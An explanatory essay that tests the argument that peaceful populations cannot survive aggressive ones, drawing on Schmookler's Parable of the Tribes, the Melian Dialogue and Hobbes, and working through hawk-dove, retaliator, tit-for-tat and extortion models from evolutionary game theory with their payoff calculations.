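# Can a peaceful population survive meeting an aggressive one?

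## The argument and what would count as survival

Political thinkers have long asked whether a peaceful population can survive contact with an aggressive one, and biologists ask it too. Pessimists answer that it cannot, because sooner or later somebody attacks and the peaceful side loses its land, its people or its peacefulness. In the long run, they argue, only populations that are aggressive, or at least ready to fight, remain. People have applied this reasoning to tribes, states, island animals facing a new predator and, recently, simulated populations of AI agents.

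The American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler gave the argument a full modern form in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can have it. But suppose one tribe wants to expand and has the strength to try, while the rest choose peace. The aggressor may kill the people of one tribe and take their land (destruction). It may conquer a second, spare the people and remake their society to serve its own (absorption). A third may flee to some remote and undesirable place, leaving its land to the aggressor (flight). A fourth may defend itself successfully, but only by becoming more like the aggressor (imitation). Schmookler argues that in all four cases the "ways of power" have spread, where power means the capacity to get one's way against somebody else's will.

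Schmookler traces aggression between societies to the start of farming, not to a violent human nature. Hunter-gatherers, he says, lived in small bands whose size was limited by the wild food available. Farming let societies grow with no obvious limit, until they ran into each other. A society that stops at its neighbour's border has to accept that scarcity will kill some of its own people. If it keeps expanding, it commits aggression, and there is no higher authority to prevent it. He reasons that at least one society will keep expanding, which is enough to end the peace.

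Selection then favors more powerful societies. Schmookler compares this to the British moths that darkened over generations as coal dust blackened their surroundings, because predators picked off the pale ones. Darkness never became the purpose of a moth's life, and in the same way power can determine which societies survive without being what most people in them care about. He limits the claim to the overall direction of history, not particular events, and calls selection for power an extremely important force, not the only one.

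### The four premises

Taken apart, the argument looks something like this:

1. Contact is unavoidable. A peaceful population will sooner or later come within reach of an aggressor, meaning a group that uses force or exploitation without provocation.
2. Aggression pays against the peaceful. The attacker gains more than it loses.
3. Losers disappear or change. They die, or they stop being the kind of society they were.
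4. No one can opt out. One aggressor forces the choice on everybody, and no population can end the contest by its own decision.

If all four hold, then given enough time only aggressors, or populations ready to fight, will be left. A world of aggressors is very different from a world of armed societies that never start a war, but it is easy to show only that the survivors must be armed and then conclude that they must be aggressors.

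For the first premise, Schmookler points out that fleeing only delays the encounter. Transport improves, land that nobody wanted becomes worth having, and rulers come to extend their territory out of habit. The British, for example, eventually reached Australia. Small bands can escape into the hills, but a dense farming society has to stay where it is. In *Better Human Story # 5*, Schmookler (2017) suggests that the process may have begun with something like the chronic warfare of New Guinea, where farming peoples have neighbours on all sides and the island limits how far they can move.

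The second premise has less support than one might expect, and some of what Schmookler writes counts against it. A conqueror who relies on force alone meets more resistance and needs more power to hold the same ground. This is why the Romans found tolerance useful, and why Machiavelli thought Florence could have ruled Tuscany if it had bullied its neighbours less. Schmookler adds that this does not save the very weak, whose resistance counts for little. He is surely right, but this means the gain from aggression depends on how strong the victim is, which is separate from how peaceful it is.

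Conquest also changes some societies much more than others. In Peru the Spanish replaced the Incas' national institutions but left much of village life as it had been. In the hills of Ceylon the British cleared the forest for company estates, brought in Tamil labourers from India and wrote new laws for nearly everything. Schmookler argues that the change is greatest where the gap in power is widest, because a much more powerful conqueror has more to gain from installing its own system. The Mongol conquests of China don't fit this explanation well, since the conquerors were absorbed by the culture they had conquered. They show that a society can lose a war and keep its way of life, but they aren't evidence about peaceful societies, because China sent armies into the steppe whenever it was strong enough.

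On the fourth premise, the political theorist Kenneth Waltz reached a similar condition for states. Fiammenghi (2018), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, reads Waltz as claiming only that competition continues unless all states, or almost all, become permanently peaceful. On this reading, Waltz never assumed that all states are aggressive. "Almost all" is a looser requirement than Schmookler's. If it is enough, a single aggressor among many peaceful states need not force the rest to compete.

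The parable may overstate how formidable a lone aggressor is, because each tribe meets it separately and none of them form an alliance. Schmookler would probably count alliances as imitation, and he gives an example. After long confrontation with Rome, the peoples along the Rhine and upper Danube joined into the larger federations of the Franks and Alamanni, which could send more men against the Roman frontier. But the four premises also allow a fifth outcome, in which a league of peaceful tribes beats off an attack and goes home.

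### Why imitation is the strongest case

Imitation supports Schmookler's argument more than any other outcome, though destruction is the one people remember. Critics can point to peoples who resisted and survived, but Schmookler can accept every such case. He would answer that "even self-defense becomes a kind of surrender", because these peoples survived by becoming like their aggressors.

Schmookler's examples are mostly about organisation. When the first cities of Mesopotamia grew strong and aggressive, the people around them had to gather into cities too. He quotes the historian C. N. Parkinson as saying that France arose from fear of England, Germany from fear of France, and Austria from fear of Germany. Japan industrialised to avoid being taken over by the Western powers. Jack Miles, the editor who sponsored the book, extended the Japanese example in an exchange with Schmookler. He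 had read a Japanese memoir according to which Japan regarded its later conquests in East Asia as simply its own Western-style colonial empire.

Survival can mean that a people survives or that its peacefulness does, and the four outcomes affect the two differently. Destruction ends both. Absorption usually leaves the people alive, and it may leave them peaceful, since a conqueror has good reason to want quiet subjects. Flight preserves both, but the people lose their land. Ecologists call this displacement, in which a population loses a place to a rival without dying out. Schmookler fairly counts flight as a win for power because the aggressor now holds more territory, but the peaceful people have not been eliminated. Imitation is the only outcome in which the people keep both their land and their independence, but if Schmookler is right, they lose their peacefulness.

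Schmookler's argument has a gap at this step. His examples show power spreading, in the form of bigger states, central command, industry and armies. A country that copies its neighbour's weapons but never uses them first has changed in many ways, perhaps all of them regrettable, but it is still peaceful in the sense that matters here, which is a settled tendency not to attack first. Imitation destroys peacefulness only if acquiring the means of war changes what people want to do with them. This apparently happened in Japan, but finding out whether it usually happens requires evidence that the parable can't provide.

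### Peaceful is not the same as weak

Peaceful populations can differ in how they respond to attack. An unconditionally peaceful population never uses force, even when attacked. A conditionally peaceful one never attacks first, but it retaliates when attacked or withdraws its cooperation when cheated. The pessimistic argument is most convincing against unconditional peace, and much of its reputation comes from readers applying it to conditional peace without noticing.

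Strength is also separate from peacefulness, since peaceful and warlike populations can each be weak or strong. When a large, aggressive people wipes out a small, peaceful one, the difference in size may explain the whole outcome. To learn whether peacefulness mattered, one has to ask how an equally small but warlike people would have fared. The case of the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, whom invaders conquered in 1835, raises this difficulty.

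The oldest famous example of a peaceful population meeting an aggressive one is in Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC the Athenians landed more than three thousand soldiers on the island of Melos. The Melians were colonists of Athens' enemy Sparta, but had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered their land. They now offered to be friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenian envoys refused, saying that their subjects would take friendship with a weak island as a sign of weakness, which would hurt Athens more than Melian hostility could. They also said that justice is only a question between equals, and that otherwise the strong do whatever is in their power and "the weak suffer what they must". The Melians objected that attacking one neutral would make enemies of all the others. They then fought, twice capturing part of the siege lines, but the help they expected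 from Sparta did not come, and they surrendered after treachery inside the city. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists to live there.

Schmookler rightly uses Melos as an example of destruction, but the Melians were not pacifists. They were neutral at first and fought when attacked, which is conditional peace, and they lost because they were few and alone. A belligerent city of that size would very likely have been destroyed too, perhaps sooner. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that Athens' subjects believed any state still independent owed this to its strength, and that Athens left it alone out of fear. This is deterrence, which prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. If the subjects were right, a strong state with no ambitions could also have deterred Athens.

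Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) poses a harder challenge to conditional peace. Hobbes argues that where no common power keeps people in check, each has reason to fear the rest, and the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery until nobody is left who could be a danger. Because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, those who would happily live within modest bounds cannot last long by defence alone. A conqueror grows with each victim, while a population that only defends itself stays the same size and eventually cannot defend itself. If this is right, a population has to expand to survive, even if it is willing to hit back.

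Yet in the next chapter Hobbes recommends something very close to conditional peace. He says people should seek peace as far as they have hope of getting it and turn to war when they cannot. They should give up their right to everything only if others do too, because anyone who does so alone makes himself prey. A power above everybody reconciles the two chapters by making it safe to stop striking first.

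Schmookler's remedy is similar. Replying to his critics in Davis, Schmookler and Manes (1985), *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'*, he called for a human-made order that would limit what societies can do to each other. By 2017 he granted that treaties and the United Nations already provide some order, but not enough to stop the most powerful states. This narrows the fourth premise to the claim that no population can opt out alone. Many might opt out together, or one might do so under outside protection, with a stronger third party providing its security.

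The classic opposing view comes from Peter Kropotkin, a Russian naturalist and anarchist who had spent years studying animals in Siberia. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), he argued that the species that practise mutual aid most are the most numerous and prosperous, and that unsociable species decay. He and Schmookler could both be right, because the mutual aid he describes goes on within a species or a single society, and it includes mutual defence. He grants that there is an immense amount of warfare and extermination between species. A people whose members are generous to each other but ferocious towards outsiders would fit his theory. His argument does give a reason not to equate peacefulness with weakness, since groups whose members help each other may be very hard to beat.

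### What would count as evidence

| Premise | Observations that would support it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact is unavoidable | Refuges shrink, and aggressors reach populations that had fled or lived apart | Peaceful populations stay out of reach for as long as aggressive ones usually last |
| Aggression pays against the peaceful | Aggressors grow at the expense of peaceful neighbours of equal strength | Retaliation or alliances make attacks cost more than they yield, or aggressors ruin each other |
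| Losers disappear or change | Conquered peoples die out or turn aggressive; defenders who arm go on to attack others | Conquered or displaced peoples stay peaceful; defenders arm and still never attack first |
| No one can opt out | A single aggressor, rare at first, transforms the whole system | Peaceful populations persist beside aggressors, a third party protects them, or the aggressors themselves turn peaceful |

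Every part of the table shares one difficulty, which is that the argument can become impossible to refute. Schmookler says that weaker ways of life may coexist with stronger ones for generations, even centuries, before selection eliminates them. Interpreted loosely enough, this means that any peaceful society that still exists can be counted as one that has not been eliminated yet. A better test is whether peaceful populations disappear faster than aggressive ones of similar strength facing similar neighbours. The comparison is needed because aggressive societies disappear too. Athens lost the Peloponnesian War, and its empire, little more than a decade after it destroyed Melos.

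## Models of a single contest: hawks, doves and retaliators

Biologists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how behaviors spread when their success depends on what others do. The work began with the question of why some animals hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint by saying that all-out fighting would harm the species. But selection works mainly on individuals, and a snake that used its fangs ought to win more mates. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, John Maynard Smith and George Price (1973) asked whether holding back could also benefit the individual.

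### Hawks and doves

In the textbook version of their model, V is the value of whatever two animals are competing for, such as a territory, and C is the loss from a serious injury. Both are measured in reproductive success, so animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or gets hurt. A dove displays but retreats unharmed as soon as its opponent attacks.

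Two doves split the prize, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or paying C, which averages (V − C)/2. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, gives the standard table, which looks like this with V = 4 and C = 10:

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
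| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Hawks are aggressors and doves are unconditionally peaceful. In the model, doves are exactly as strong as hawks but never use their strength.

In a population of doves everyone gets 2. A hawk among them gets 4, so hawks multiply. Modellers call the growth of a strategy that starts out rare an invasion. But as hawks become common, they meet each other more often. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, and a dove averages 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = 0.4, which is V/C. Above that share hawks do worse than doves and their share falls, so the invasion stops at 40%.

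By then hawks and doves both average a payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 that doves averaged before any hawk arrived. Still, doves make up 60% of the population even though they never defend themselves, because hawks injure each other and a dove loses nothing by running away.

If C = 2, two hawks get (4 − 2)/2 = 1 each from a fight, so fighting beats retreating even against another hawk. Hawks now average 4 − 3p and doves still average 2 − 2p, which puts hawks ahead at every possible share. Doves vanish, and the hawks are left with 1 each, half of what doves get in a population without hawks. In this model, aggression therefore eliminates unconditional peace when the value of the prize exceeds the harm from injury, but not when it is smaller.

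Maynard Smith and Price found that total war became the best strategy if retreating unhurt was as bad as a serious injury. They had in mind a species whose males fight only once in their lives and have everything at stake. A farming people with nowhere to flee is in much the same position.

### What counts as stable

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. To put this exactly, write E(A, B) for the payoff to A when it meets B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

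- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The first condition covers the period when the newcomer, J, is rare and almost everyone it meets plays I. The second applies if J does just as well as I against I. J can then become common by luck, and J players begin to meet each other, so I is safe only if it does better against J than J does against itself.

With C = 10, neither hawk nor dove is stable on its own. A hawk among doves gets 4 while the doves get 2, and a dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −3. Only a mixture is stable, and Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that it can take two forms. Either 40% of the animals always attack, or every animal attacks 40% of the time. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the second population has no animal that is always peaceful.

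### Adding a retaliator

Doves are a poor stand-in for most peaceful peoples, who would fight if somebody attacked them. A retaliator shares with anyone who is peaceful and fights anyone who attacks, which makes it conditionally peaceful. With V = 4 and C = 10 again, the table grows to this:

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | −3 |
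| Dove | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliator | −3 | 2 | 2 |

A hawk among retaliators gets −3 while the retaliators get 2 from each other, so hawks cannot invade. This remains true with C = 2, the case in which hawks wipe out doves, because the hawk gets 1 and the retaliators still get 2. Retaliators can also replace hawks. In a population containing only those two, both get the same payoff against hawks, but retaliators also share with each other, so they always do better.

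The 1973 paper reached a similar result by simulation. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies, including a peaceful one called "mouse", and ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win scored 60 points, a serious injury scored −100, and each dangerous blow had a 10% chance of causing such an injury. Hawks averaged −18.1 against retaliators, while retaliators averaged 29 against each other. Mice also did better against hawks than hawks did against each other, averaging 19.5 compared with −19.5.

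But the simulated population doesn't necessarily end up wholly peaceful. One of the five strategies, the prober-retaliator, is usually peaceful but occasionally attacks, and keeps attacking if its opponent doesn't hit back. Once mice exceed 7% of the population, probers replace plain retaliators as the main type. Maynard Smith and Price add that real populations always include young, old, sick and injured animals that behave like mice whatever their genes. The pessimists therefore have a real point, because a prober is still an aggressor, even though it leaves alone animals that defend themselves.

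Retaliation also fails if the first blow usually decides the fight. Maynard Smith and Price considered raising the chance of serious injury per blow from 10% to 90%. Hawk then became evolutionarily stable, because striking first gave an advantage. Hobbes's argument for anticipation applies under this condition. Maynard Smith and Price thought such species were probably rare, since weapons that dangerous would also kill the owner's relatives.

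### How doves undo the retaliators' peace

Retaliators have no advantage over doves in a population made up only of the two. Nobody fights and everyone gets 2, so selection favors neither, and the share of doves can drift up or down by chance. Maynard Smith and Price called retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy while noting that mouse did equally well against it. Retaliator doesn't meet the formal definition given later in the same paper, because the second condition requires it to do better than mouse and it only ties.

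Suppose doves have reached a share d of the population and the rest are retaliators. An arriving hawk gets 4 from each dove and −3 from each retaliator, an average of 7d − 3. Everyone else gets 2, so the hawk does better than they do once d exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. The general threshold is C/(V + C), and with C = 2 it falls to a third. A long peace can therefore leave too few retaliators to keep hawks out.

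The outcome depends on the cost of injury, C. With C = 10, a retaliator loses 3 on average when it meets a hawk, and a dove loses nothing. Doves do better than retaliators whenever hawks are present, so the retaliators die out and the population settles at 40% hawks and 60% doves. A rare retaliator can't reinvade, because it would average 0 in a population averaging 1.2. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (Kleshnina, Filar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same split between two outcomes for V = 2 and C = 4. A population that starts with enough retaliators drives the hawks out, and one that starts with too few ends as a mixture of hawks and doves. With C = 2, retaliators do better, since fighting a hawk gains them 1 on average and yielding would gain them 0. The hawks reduce the number of doves, and then the retaliators drive out the hawks.

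Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, found this kind of cycle in the five-strategy game. Mice drift in among the retaliators until hawks, probers or bullies can invade (bullies attack the peaceful and run from anyone who fights back). The population may then return to retaliators and begin again. The cycle disappears only if the prize is worth less than the time wasted competing for it, in which case a mixture of bullies and retaliators is stable.

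The drift depends on an exact tie between doves and retaliators, which is unlikely to occur in nature, so it is hard to say how seriously to take it. Zeeman reports in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* that once the original game is adjusted so that small changes no longer matter, retaliators become properly stable, but so does a rival mixture of hawks and bullies. Kleshnina and colleagues broke the tie the other way by letting animals make mistakes, as they might in unfamiliar surroundings. With the errors the researchers chose, even rare mistakes gave doves an advantage over retaliators, and frequent ones favoured hawks outright. The table also assumes that staying ready to fight doesn't reduce a retaliator's payoff. If weapons and training reduce it even slightly, doves gain ground steadily rather than by chance.

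### When one side is stronger

The model so far assumes that both sides fight equally well, which was not true of Athens and Melos. Let q be the attacker's chance of beating someone who resists. With V = 4 and C = 10, the attacker's average payoff against someone who resists is 4q − 10(1 − q), or 14q − 10. At even odds this is −3, as before.

If the alternative is to withdraw with nothing, attacking is the better choice once q exceeds 10/14, or 5/7. This matches the dove threshold because the two inequalities reduce to the same one. If the alternative is to share the prize and take 2, attacking is better only when q exceeds 12/14, or 6/7. A willingness to share therefore protects the defender a little, by raising the chance of winning an attacker needs from 71% to 86%. Above 6/7, a purely self-interested attacker will fight a retaliator just as a hawk would, regardless of the defender's peacefulness.

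The defender also does worse by fighting back than by giving way, which is worth 0. Fighting back is worth −3 at equal strength and −8 when the attacker has a 6/7 chance of winning. Retaliators deter hawks in the model because they always fight back, even at a loss. A defender free to choose would be tempted to give way, and an attacker that expected this could attack even with a much lower chance of winning.

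Animals seem to take strength into account. Maynard Smith and Price expected that animals would use a harmless trial of strength to predict how a serious fight was likely to go, then press weaker opponents and retreat from stronger ones. Funnel-web spiders do something close to this. Early in a dispute they shake the web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider leaves. Gluing a small lead weight to the likely loser's back can make it the winner. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) also describes experimental support for the idea that the probable loser withdraws, with a damselfly as an exception. These withdrawals keep fights rare, but the weaker animal still goes without the prize.

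### Contests with many players

Hawks and doves can also meet in groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (Chen, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2017) models N animals competing for one resource. If any hawk is present, all the doves flee. The hawks then fight over the resource, and their total injuries grow with the number of hawks. Doves persist if the injury cost C exceeds V/(N − 1). For pairs this is the standard rule that C must exceed V, but for groups of five C need only exceed V/4.

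Doves can therefore survive in larger groups when V = 4 and C = 2, a case in which they could not survive before. For groups of five, the formulas give a population of about 41% doves and an average payoff of about 0.02, compared with 0.8 in a population of doves alone. Doves survive here because the hawks have made the prize worth almost nothing to everybody.

Chen and colleagues then allow doves to defend themselves together. If the doves in a group reach a certain proportion, they expel the hawks and share both the losses from doing so and the prize. This resembles the league of peaceful tribes that Schmookler's parable leaves out. When the required proportion is low and the losses from expulsion are small, doves take over from any starting point. When those losses are larger, the population ends up all doves or all hawks, depending on how many doves there were at the start. In other versions,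 the two coexist, or doves take over completely because hawks suffer heavy losses from injury.

The doves' easiest victories, however, depend on generous assumptions. In the most favourable case, doves need to make up only a fifth of the group to expel the hawks. One dove in a group of five can then expel four hawks, which makes it formidable as well as peaceful. The doves also all share the burden of the fight, so none can benefit without fighting, as the free riders that caused the retaliators to fail did.

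### Memory, groups and extinction

The animals in these models don't remember earlier contests. A retaliator responds to an attack only during the contest in which it happens, and it treats a hawk it has fought before like any new opponent. Maynard Smith listed earlier contests with the same opponent among the most important factors missing from his models. Memory makes other strategies possible, such as tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last move. It also lets a population shun known aggressors without fighting them.

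The basic model also leaves out groups, which overstates the doves' chances of survival. Hawks stop at 40% because they fight each other as readily as they fight anyone else, which soldiers in the same army don't do. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, added "cooperators", who act as doves inside their own group and as hawks towards everyone outside it. He simulated 16 populations that began with 92% doves and in which fighting still brought a net gain on average. Doves disappeared from all but one, where even large differences in payoff had no effect on growth.

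If recognising one's own side carried no penalty, hawks died out as well and only cooperators remained. If it did carry a penalty, the outcome could depend on the starting numbers. With otherwise identical settings, 300 hawks in a population of 10,000 took over completely, while 170 hawks ended up sharing the population with two groups of cooperators. Kropotkin's mutual aid does very well in this model, but the successful cooperators are peaceful only towards their own side.

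Extinction is the hardest of the three omissions to notice, because modellers often talk about strategies dying out. In the usual equation, which Durrett states, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average. The equation tracks these shares but not the number of animals. When the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.2, a real population might shrink or collapse, but in the model the shares still add up to 100%, and doves could hold a steady 60% even as the population died out.

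A strategy's share of the population can also fall to zero without any deaths. Zeeman assumes that each animal has one fixed strategy, which its offspring inherit, but adds that payoffs could instead stand for rewards that people learn from. In that case, doves disappear because they see hawks prospering and choose to become hawks too. The equation is the same whether the aggressors killed the peaceful or the peaceful copied them, so it cannot show which of Schmookler's outcomes occurred, destruction or imitation.

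## Models of repeated dealings: when exploiters can take over

Hawks and doves forget each fight as soon as it is over. Neighbouring peoples usually don't, and one that loses its cattle to a raid this year can refuse to trade with the raiders next year. Game theorists study this kind of response with the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs:

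| Payoff to a player who | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

A player always gets more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs in the hawk-dove game where hawks wiped out the doves (4, 2, 1 and 0) follow the same order.

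If each pair plays only once, unconditional cooperators decline relative to defectors, whatever the proportion of each. When a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 3x for a cooperator and 1 + 4x for a defector.

Repetition changes this only if the players don't know when the game will end. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so if both players know which round is last, both defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume a fixed chance of another round after each one.

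### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the repeated game, then had every program play every other for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod then held a larger contest whose entrants knew the earlier results, and tit-for-tat won again. Like the retaliators, it is conditionally peaceful, but it responds to what happened in earlier rounds.

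Tit-for-tat can't outscore anyone it plays, because it never defects more often than its opponent. It won Axelrod's contest on total points, but a knockout tournament would have eliminated it early. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, conclude that its success depended heavily on how Axelrod set up the contest. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that consistently did well.

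So the tournaments don't establish that tit-for-tat is the best way to play. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published a better, evolutionary argument for it in 1981, about which strategies can spread through a population and which can resist newcomers. The argument doesn't require the players to have foresight, or even brains, so they could apply it to bacteria as well as people.

### How many reciprocators it takes

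Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round each time, which makes the average game ten rounds long. A constant defector gets 5 from tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in each of the nine that follow on average, for a total of 14. The full table looks like this:

| Total score to | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
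| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Repetition doesn't help unconditional cooperators, because they cooperate whatever the other player did in earlier rounds. In a population where a fraction x are unconditional cooperators and the rest are defectors, the cooperators average 30x and the defectors average 10 + 40x.

Tit-for-tat does much better. If a share x of the population plays it and the rest always defect, a tit-for-tat player averages 30x + 9(1 − x), or 9 + 21x. A defector averages 14x + 10(1 − x), or 10 + 4x. The two are equal when x = 1/17, so tit-for-tat grows once it exceeds about 6% of the population. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player scores only one point less than another defector would. Against another tit-for-tat player, it scores 20 points more than defectors score against each other.

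That calculation assumes that everyone meets at random, so a few newcomers would rarely meet each other. But newcomers often arrive together. If a few tit-for-tat players settle among defectors and have a share p of their meetings with each other, they average 9 + 21p, while the defectors, who hardly ever meet them, still score 10. The newcomers do better if p exceeds 1/21, so they need only about 5% of their meetings to be with each other, however rare they are in the population.

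This tendency of like to meet like is called assortment. In *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, Requejo-Martínez (2013) treats it as the basic condition for altruism to evolve, because altruists can prosper only if enough of the benefits they provide go to other altruists.

Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. A defector among tit-for-tat players gets 14 from each of them and only 10 from a fellow defector, so it does worse arriving in a group than alone. A lone aggressor in this example scores less than half of what its neighbours do, while a small group of reciprocators can transform a population of aggressors, contrary to Schmookler's fourth premise that a single aggressor forces the choice on everybody.

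How easily exploiters can take over depends heavily on how long the relationship lasts. If the chance of another round is two-thirds, games average three rounds, and tit-for-tat must make up a third of the population before it can spread. Below two-thirds, a player in a tit-for-tat population can gain by defecting every other round, and below one-half, by defecting every round. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found a similar pattern in simulations with many more strategies, where cooperation was unlikely to evolve when players interacted for fewer than about ten rounds.

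### How defectors come back

Tit-for-tat has the same weakness as the retaliators, because unconditional cooperators can drift in during a long peace. If their share of the population is c, a lone defector gets 50 from each of them and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, an average of 14 + 36c. Everyone else gets 30. Once c exceeds 4/9, the defector does better than the others and its strategy spreads.

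A tit-for-tat player gets 9 from a defector and an unconditional cooperator gets nothing, so the defectors eliminate the unconditional cooperators first. In the hawk-dove game with costly injuries, by contrast, retaliators suffered more from hawks than doves did. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, the defectors meet only each other and tit-for-tat players. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 1/17 of the population, they recover. If not, the defectors stay until a new cluster forms.

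*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) explains why a cleverer strategy can't escape this. For any strategy that a population might settle on, some other strategy does equally well against it, can spread by chance, and then allows a third to invade. This is true however much memory or intelligence a strategy has. Simulations agree with the theory if they run for long enough. Even in Axelrod's own evolutionary simulations, which lasted at most 150 generations, cooperation collapsed into defection and returned.

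How much time such a population spends at peace varies a lot. In the simplest version in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, with 100 players and a 1% error rate, the population usually went from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Constant defection was the most common strategy overall. García and Traulsen simulated only 20 players and found that the population spent much of its time in the peaceful mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. But they also found that modellers overestimate cooperation when they include only these three strategies, because two of the three are cooperative. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, could shift the outcome from cooperation to defection by changing how often strategies mutate, how fast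 players replace each other or how much they remember.

The pessimists are right that no peaceful strategy in this game is safe forever, but constant defection isn't safe either. The population keeps returning to peace, so aggression has not permanently eliminated it.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Real neighbours also make mistakes. A patrol crosses the border by accident, or a chief blames the wrong village for a theft. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 a round, until another mistake occurs. That second mistake is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation. Over a very long game, both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds and they average 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

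Generous tit-for-tat solves this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. The payoffs determine how often it can safely do so. Suppose it forgives a share g of defections, and an opponent defects every other round. The opponent gets 5 when it defects and an average of 3g in the next round, when it cooperates. Its average payoff is (5 + 3g)/2, which is more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating if g exceeds a third. A peaceful player can therefore forgive almost one defection in three without making exploitation profitable, provided the relationship is long.

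Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the one after. García and van Veelen report that win-stay lose-shift outperforms tit-for-tat when players make mistakes. Although it recovers quickly from mistakes, it is a poor defence against a constant defector, because it goes back to cooperating every second round. With a 90% chance of another round each time, the defector alternately earns 5 and 1, for an average total of about 31, slightly more than the 30 that win-stay lose-shift players get from each other.

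### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a subtler exploiter than the constant defector. It cooperates just often enough that its victim does better by cooperating, and it keeps most of the benefit. It has four fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These can be set so that the exploiter's average gain over mutual defection, which scores 1 per round, is a chosen multiple of its victim's gain, whatever the victim does.

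Press and Dyson give an example in which the extortioner's gain above 1 is three times the victim's. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the victim defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and zero after both defected. Against a victim who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven. The extortioner then averages 3.73 and the victim 1.91, so their gains above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91.

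The victim can't improve on this by changing its own behaviour, since anything that lowers the extortioner's score also lowers the victim's. Press and Dyson simulated victims that made small changes to raise their own scores, and all of them ended up cooperating fully with a player who was exploiting them. A victim who understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, and hope for better terms. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner never reconsiders. The arrangement looks a lot like tribute, or what Schmookler called absorption, and the peaceful side may even be better off than it would be at war.

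A strategy that wins its matches doesn't necessarily spread. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, pointed out that extortioners do very badly against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so once two of them have both defected, they keep defecting and each averages 1. Among unconditional cooperators, extortioners from Press and Dyson's example would spread only to 4/9 of the population. Beyond that, much like the hawks, they would meet each other too often to keep spreading.

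Extortioners can't begin to spread among tit-for-tat players. Over a long game, tit-for-tat averages the same score as its opponent, while the extortioner's gain above 1 must be three times its opponent's. Both conditions hold only if each player scores 1, and tit-for-tat players score 3 with one another. Playing tit-for-tat amounts to refusing the extortioner's terms, which Press and Dyson considered harmful to the player who refuses. Refusing does lower that player's score, but the population still does well while extortioners are rare, because most games are between tit-for-tat players.

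Adami and Hintze tested a related strategy, which holds any opponent to an average score of 2, against win-stay lose-shift. It beat win-stay lose-shift in every match, by about 2.45 to 2, but still died out, even when it began with 90% of the population. Win-stay lose-shift players scored 3 against each other, which more than made up for the matches they lost.

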